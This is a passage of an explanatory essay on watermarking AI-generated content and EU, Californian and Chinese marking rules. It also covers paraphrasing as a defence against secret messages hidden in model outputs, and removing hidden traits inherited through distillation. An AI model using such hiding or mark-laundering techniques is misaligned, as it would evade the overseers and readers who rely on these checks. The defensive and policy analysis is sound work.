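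Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the trained model instead of altering the data. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher, each dataset covering a different task. The skills learned should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method finds the most consistent change and removes it, without anyone having to know the trait beforehand. But it always finds a change to remove, so a person has to check that the change reflects an unwanted trait. The tests covered only animal preferences.

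### What conversion costs the defender

The most obvious drawback of paraphrasing is that it can lower quality. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it reduced performance by 8% on general instructions but made little difference to maths explanations. It added only about 5% to the price of running GPT-4 in 2023, but a cheap paraphraser is more likely to get the meaning of a difficult text wrong. Small changes in wording matter more in a contract or a medical instruction than in a chat.

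Conversion also destroys evidence. A warden who rewrites every letter may prevent an escape but can't later prove that anyone was planning to escape. By the data processing inequality, no one can recover from the copy what the conversion removed, so a developer should keep the original under restricted access. Rewording a suspicious training dataset before examining it could likewise weaken the pattern that Jürß and Liò look for, just as rewording a text before running Fast-DetectGPT removed much of the difference between AI and human writing.

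Paraphrasing removes watermarks along with secret messages, because a paraphraser can't distinguish them. Two of the hiding methods Roger and Greenblatt tested were adapted from green-list watermarks. A provider that paraphrases its model's answers therefore has to add its watermark afterwards, for example to the paraphraser's output.

With images, a platform can avoid most of this loss. It can read the watermark from the original, give a cleaned copy to the classifier and show users the original. That doesn't work for hidden messages or training data, where the purpose of conversion is to keep the original from the recipient.

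Rewording another company's outputs before training on them can remove hidden traits, which is a legitimate safety measure, but it also keeps the student model from inheriting a watermark. An investigator then can't tell whether the developer reworded the outputs for safety or to hide where they came from.

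## Are marks that can be removed still worth requiring?

Removable marks are worth requiring to label ordinary AI content, much of which loses its marks by accident. They can also expose large campaigns, because each item is another chance for a mark to survive. But they are weak evidence about any single text or picture, and someone who needs only one convincing fake can often remove them. The European Union now requires such marks, and the code of practice for its rules names the analog hole.

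### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put detectable, machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December, as Luiza Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

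The marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), robust marking still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. Providers must use established technology but don't have to use experimental methods. They therefore can't cite the theorem that strong watermarks are impossible as a reason not to use a weak one. The guidelines aren't binding, and in July the European Commission (2026) approved only their content, leaving formal adoption until the translations were ready.

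The law exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The Commission's examples include grammar correction, transcription, format conversion and translation. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning.

The translation exemption leaves a lawful route for laundering. Suppose a model writes a watermarked article in French, and someone runs it through a program that only translates. Translation removes nearly all of a word-choice watermark, and the program's provider doesn't have to add a new one. The English article then has little or no sign of its origin, although both providers may have followed the rules.

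The AI Act also puts no duty on platforms that merely distribute content. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks, but The Washington Post's test showed that many marks disappear on platforms. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and marks could help them do so.

Enforcement has barely begun. The European AI Board, where member states coordinate, discussed enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties on 17 September (Brinsa, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, 2026). Poland's AI office opened on 28 October with powers to inspect companies and order them to stop using a system. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes it as the EU's first fully established national AI enforcement body and reports that common technical standards for marking are still being drafted (*欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*,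 2026).

### Two layers for files, one for loose text

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Code is voluntary, according to the Commission's page on it, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board judged it adequate on 8 and 9 July.

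By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list of signatories didn't include Midjourney, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU, and they have to justify their own methods to the authorities.

The Code requires both a signed record and an imperceptible watermark for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Text outside such a file, like a chatbot's answer, needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata. Copying a report from a marked document into an email therefore removes the signed record and leaves only the watermark.

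Very short text is exempt, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens needs a watermark. The green-list example showed that at that length, a detector may recognise an exact copy but will probably miss a reworded one.

The Code makes fingerprinting and logging optional and doesn't accept them as sufficient on their own. Lookup survives rewording better than a watermark does, but the Code cites privacy, security and cost as reasons for caution. Signatories that keep such records must give users control over them and delete them once they have served their purpose.

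The Code also allows a single layer for AI systems built into physical products whose output is mainly instructive, and the Commission gives a car's navigation system as an example. The product must have effective technical measures to stop the output from leaving it, for example through capture or export. Hardly any product could meet this condition if it were taken literally, since a passenger can photograph the screen or record the spoken directions with a phone. The exception makes more sense as a judgement about risk, because few people would try to deceive anyone with driving directions.

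### A duty to survive the analog hole

Commitment 3 of the Code lists three groups of ordinary conversions that marks should withstand. The third is titled "survival of the analogue hole". The table compares each group with results from earlier sections.

| Group in the Code | Conversions it names | Examples of measured survival |
|---|---|---|
| In-place changes | Noise, filtering, compression, screenshots, screen recording, voice enhancement, word substitution, lookalike characters, new file formats | SynthID-O detected in at least 99.9% of images after severe noise or compression |
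| Desynchronisation | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation, changes of pitch or speed, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase, translation cycles | SynthID-O detected in 99.97% of images after severe spatial changes; SynthID-Text in 49.8% of texts after heavier paraphrase and 23.2% after a round trip through French |
| The analog hole | Printing and scanning, text recognition, playing and re-recording sound, filming a screen | StegaStamp's decoder read about 91% of bits from photographed screens and prints |

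The list is thorough, but the Code sets no minimum detection rate for any of these conversions. Marks have to keep working as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art. A text watermark that disappears from half of all paraphrased texts might therefore comply, if no established method does better. "Translation cycles" presumably means translating a text into another language and back. Ordinary one-way translation, which does more damage, isn't named, although the list is open-ended.

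Signatories also have to assess how well their marks resist attacks that copy, remove, regenerate or modify them, but they choose which threats are plausible for their systems. Under the Code, compliance depends on how all the layers perform together, so a screenshot that loses its signed record is acceptable if the watermark survives. Protection against the analog hole therefore depends mostly on the watermark.

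Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test and report on their marks using internal benchmarks and industry practice. The measure on testing doesn't require them to publish the results. Publishing them would help fill the gap in public tests of deployed watermarks.

Signatories of the Code must offer free detectors, although smaller signatories may charge heavy users. If the public may see the content, they must also have access to the detector. This conflicts with Felten's advice to keep detectors private. The Code suggests limiting the number of requests, which would slow an attacker who tests one altered copy after another. It also lets providers restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, but mainly because the detectors' results may mislead people.

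By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can send queries to one another's detectors, add a public signpost that identifies the right detector, or build a shared service. A teacher might then need only one search to check an essay against several providers.

### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers publicly available generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The act leaves out text, where marks are easiest to remove, though its requirement for other media sounds stricter than the EU's standard. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

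China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels on content that might confuse the public, and hidden labels in file metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a screenshot can remove the compulsory hidden label while leaving the visible one.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Files, through metadata |
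| Visible label from the provider | Optional | Users must have the option | Required for content that might confuse the public |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Must check files for labels and tell users |
| Users who remove marks | Signatories' terms prohibit tampering with metadata | No general ban | Malicious removal or forgery is illegal |

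California and China thus both regulate the platforms, which the EU's AI Act does not. This difference matters most for accidental laundering.

### What removable marks can achieve

Removable marks can still identify AI content shared by people who aren't trying to hide its origin. An image watermark, for example, usually survives a screenshot. Much of the remaining loss occurs because platforms don't label the content. Indicator's audit tested platforms with content from the same companies' AI tools and found that some labelled much more of it than others, so the weaker platforms could label much more without any improvement in the marks.

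Marks may also be more useful against large campaigns than their survival rates suggest. Suppose a propaganda site publishes 200 AI-written articles, reworded so thoroughly that a detector finds the mark in only 10% of them. The detector would flag about 20 articles. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 2 of 200 human-written articles. One flag would be weak evidence, but a site with only human-written articles would almost never reach 20 by chance. This assumes that errors are independent and that rewording doesn't increase false alarms. An honest site that translated its articles with a watermarked model could also be flagged many times, so an investigator would still have to find out how the site used AI.

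Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, notes that another model can remove Claude's watermark but may make the text worse, because without information about which words carry the mark, it has to change many of them. This drawback shrinks as models get better at rewriting. A script can also reword the thousandth article as easily as the first, so the drawback probably deters casual users more than organised ones.

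AI developers want marks for their own use, to keep AI text out of their training data. Laundering is less of a problem here because most people who post AI text online aren't trying to deceive a training crawler. If 30% of a collection is AI text, and a filter removes 60% of the AI text and 1% of the human text, the AI share falls to about 15%. A developer can currently detect only its own text watermark, so shared detectors would make such filters much more useful.

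The strength of these arguments depends partly on how often people remove marks deliberately. Neither The Washington Post's test nor Indicator's audit measured this, because both examined what platforms did to files the journalists had posted themselves. A provider that stored fingerprints of its images could estimate the rate by searching for public copies and counting how many had lost their watermark, but it would still have to distinguish deliberate removal from ordinary editing.

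Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. This suggests that labels affect what people do, which is a reason to require them, but it also gives anyone who depends on an audience a reason to remove them.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

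When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, some critics objected to marking text at all. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that a model should choose the best word every time. He accepts compromises for speed or cost because they serve the user, but not compromises made to record where the text came from.

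Part of this objection is based on a misunderstanding. Gruber describes a system that favours words on a green list, whereas Claude's watermark changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose among likely words. Even without a watermark, Claude would choose randomly among those words and wouldn't always pick the best one. Anthropic also cites a test on live Gemini traffic in which Google found no statistically significant difference between the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers. Such ratings might miss a slight loss of nuance, though. The Code also doesn't stop another provider from using a green list.

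Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, argues that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. According to Uuk, she and her colleagues discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers for this reason. Dino Pedreschi, another drafter, agrees.

A more serious objection is that marks can cast suspicion on honest users. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a communications team that writes a press release and uses Claude only to tidy, format or translate it, but whose finished text may still carry an AI mark. Stan's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) contrasts this with the rules for publishers, who can leave an entirely AI-written article on a matter of public interest unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

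Translation is a much better example than Stan's proofread email, where a few corrections will usually leave too little of the mark to detect. The Commission exempts translation from marking, but Claude marks the whole translated text. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the detector can't distinguish the result from an essay that Claude wrote. People who work in a second language would probably face most of the false suspicion.

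Anthropic could reduce this problem by leaving the watermark out of translations, but then anyone could get unmarked text by asking for a translation. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI, which signed the same Code, was still focusing on images and audio in August, according to Axios.

### When a missing mark looks like proof

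As marks become common, people may start to assume that unmarked content is human-made. Uuk reports that Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects people to shift from judging for themselves whether something is AI-generated to looking for a verified symbol. That would be an improvement only if the symbol appeared reliably.

Suppose 40% of the images on a platform are AI-made. If the platform labels 67% of them, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in the audit, and mislabels no real ones, 18% of the unlabelled images are AI-made. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, about 36% of them are, so a missing label is almost no evidence that an image is real. Missing labels mislead readers most when readers assume that labelling works much better than it does.

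Better labelling helps readers recognise most AI images but makes the few whose labels have been removed more likely to deceive them. If nearly every AI image has a label, readers have good reason to trust unlabelled ones, and a forger who removes the label from a fake benefits from that trust. Glickman and Honig had the same disagreement about copy protection.

A detector can avoid adding to the confusion by warning, next to every negative result, that content without a mark may still be AI-generated. This warning would be easy to add, and Anthropic gives it in its own documentation. The Code requires detectors to show whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique, but its measure on displaying results doesn't require the warning.

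### Forged marks

A forged mark makes human work look AI-generated, and forging one can be as simple as using the AI service that applies it. In the reversal attack from Microsoft's study, someone makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool, and the tool adds a real watermark.

This works best when nobody can find the original to compare. A newspaper's photograph is usually on its website, but a bystander's picture of a police shooting, shared through private messages, may have no public copy. Similarly, asking Claude to paraphrase a politician's speech marks the paraphrase but not the official transcript.

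The Code requires signatories to measure whether their systems can detect marks that someone has modified to misrepresent the content's origin. This helps against a mark transplanted from one image to another, but not against a genuine mark that an AI tool adds when someone makes a trivial edit. Detectors could help in the second case by showing which part of the picture the AI changed, which the Code allows but does not require.

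### Google makes its visible mark optional

On 14 August 2026, Google announced that users could remove the visible watermark from what they make with its AI tools (Bonk, *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*, 2026). According to Thurrott, the change covers images, videos and songs, except in countries whose laws require the marks. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, described it as a balance between creative control and safety. TechRadar reports that the invisible SynthID mark and the signed metadata remain.

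Visible marks had caused practical problems. In *Regression*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that Google's video tool treated the star-shaped mark as an object in the scene and animated or distorted it from frame to frame. EU law didn't prevent the change, because Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks. Businesses and organisations that use an AI system must visibly label deepfakes, but people acting privately don't have to.

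A visible mark is easy to crop out, but it survives screenshots, printing and photographs of a screen, and people can see it without a detector, unlike a hidden mark. Previously, someone who received an unaltered screenshot of a Gemini picture could see the star. Now, if the creator has switched the star off, that person has to become suspicious, know that a detector exists and upload the picture. China's measures also let a provider supply content without the visible label, but only if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider has to keep a record for at least six months.
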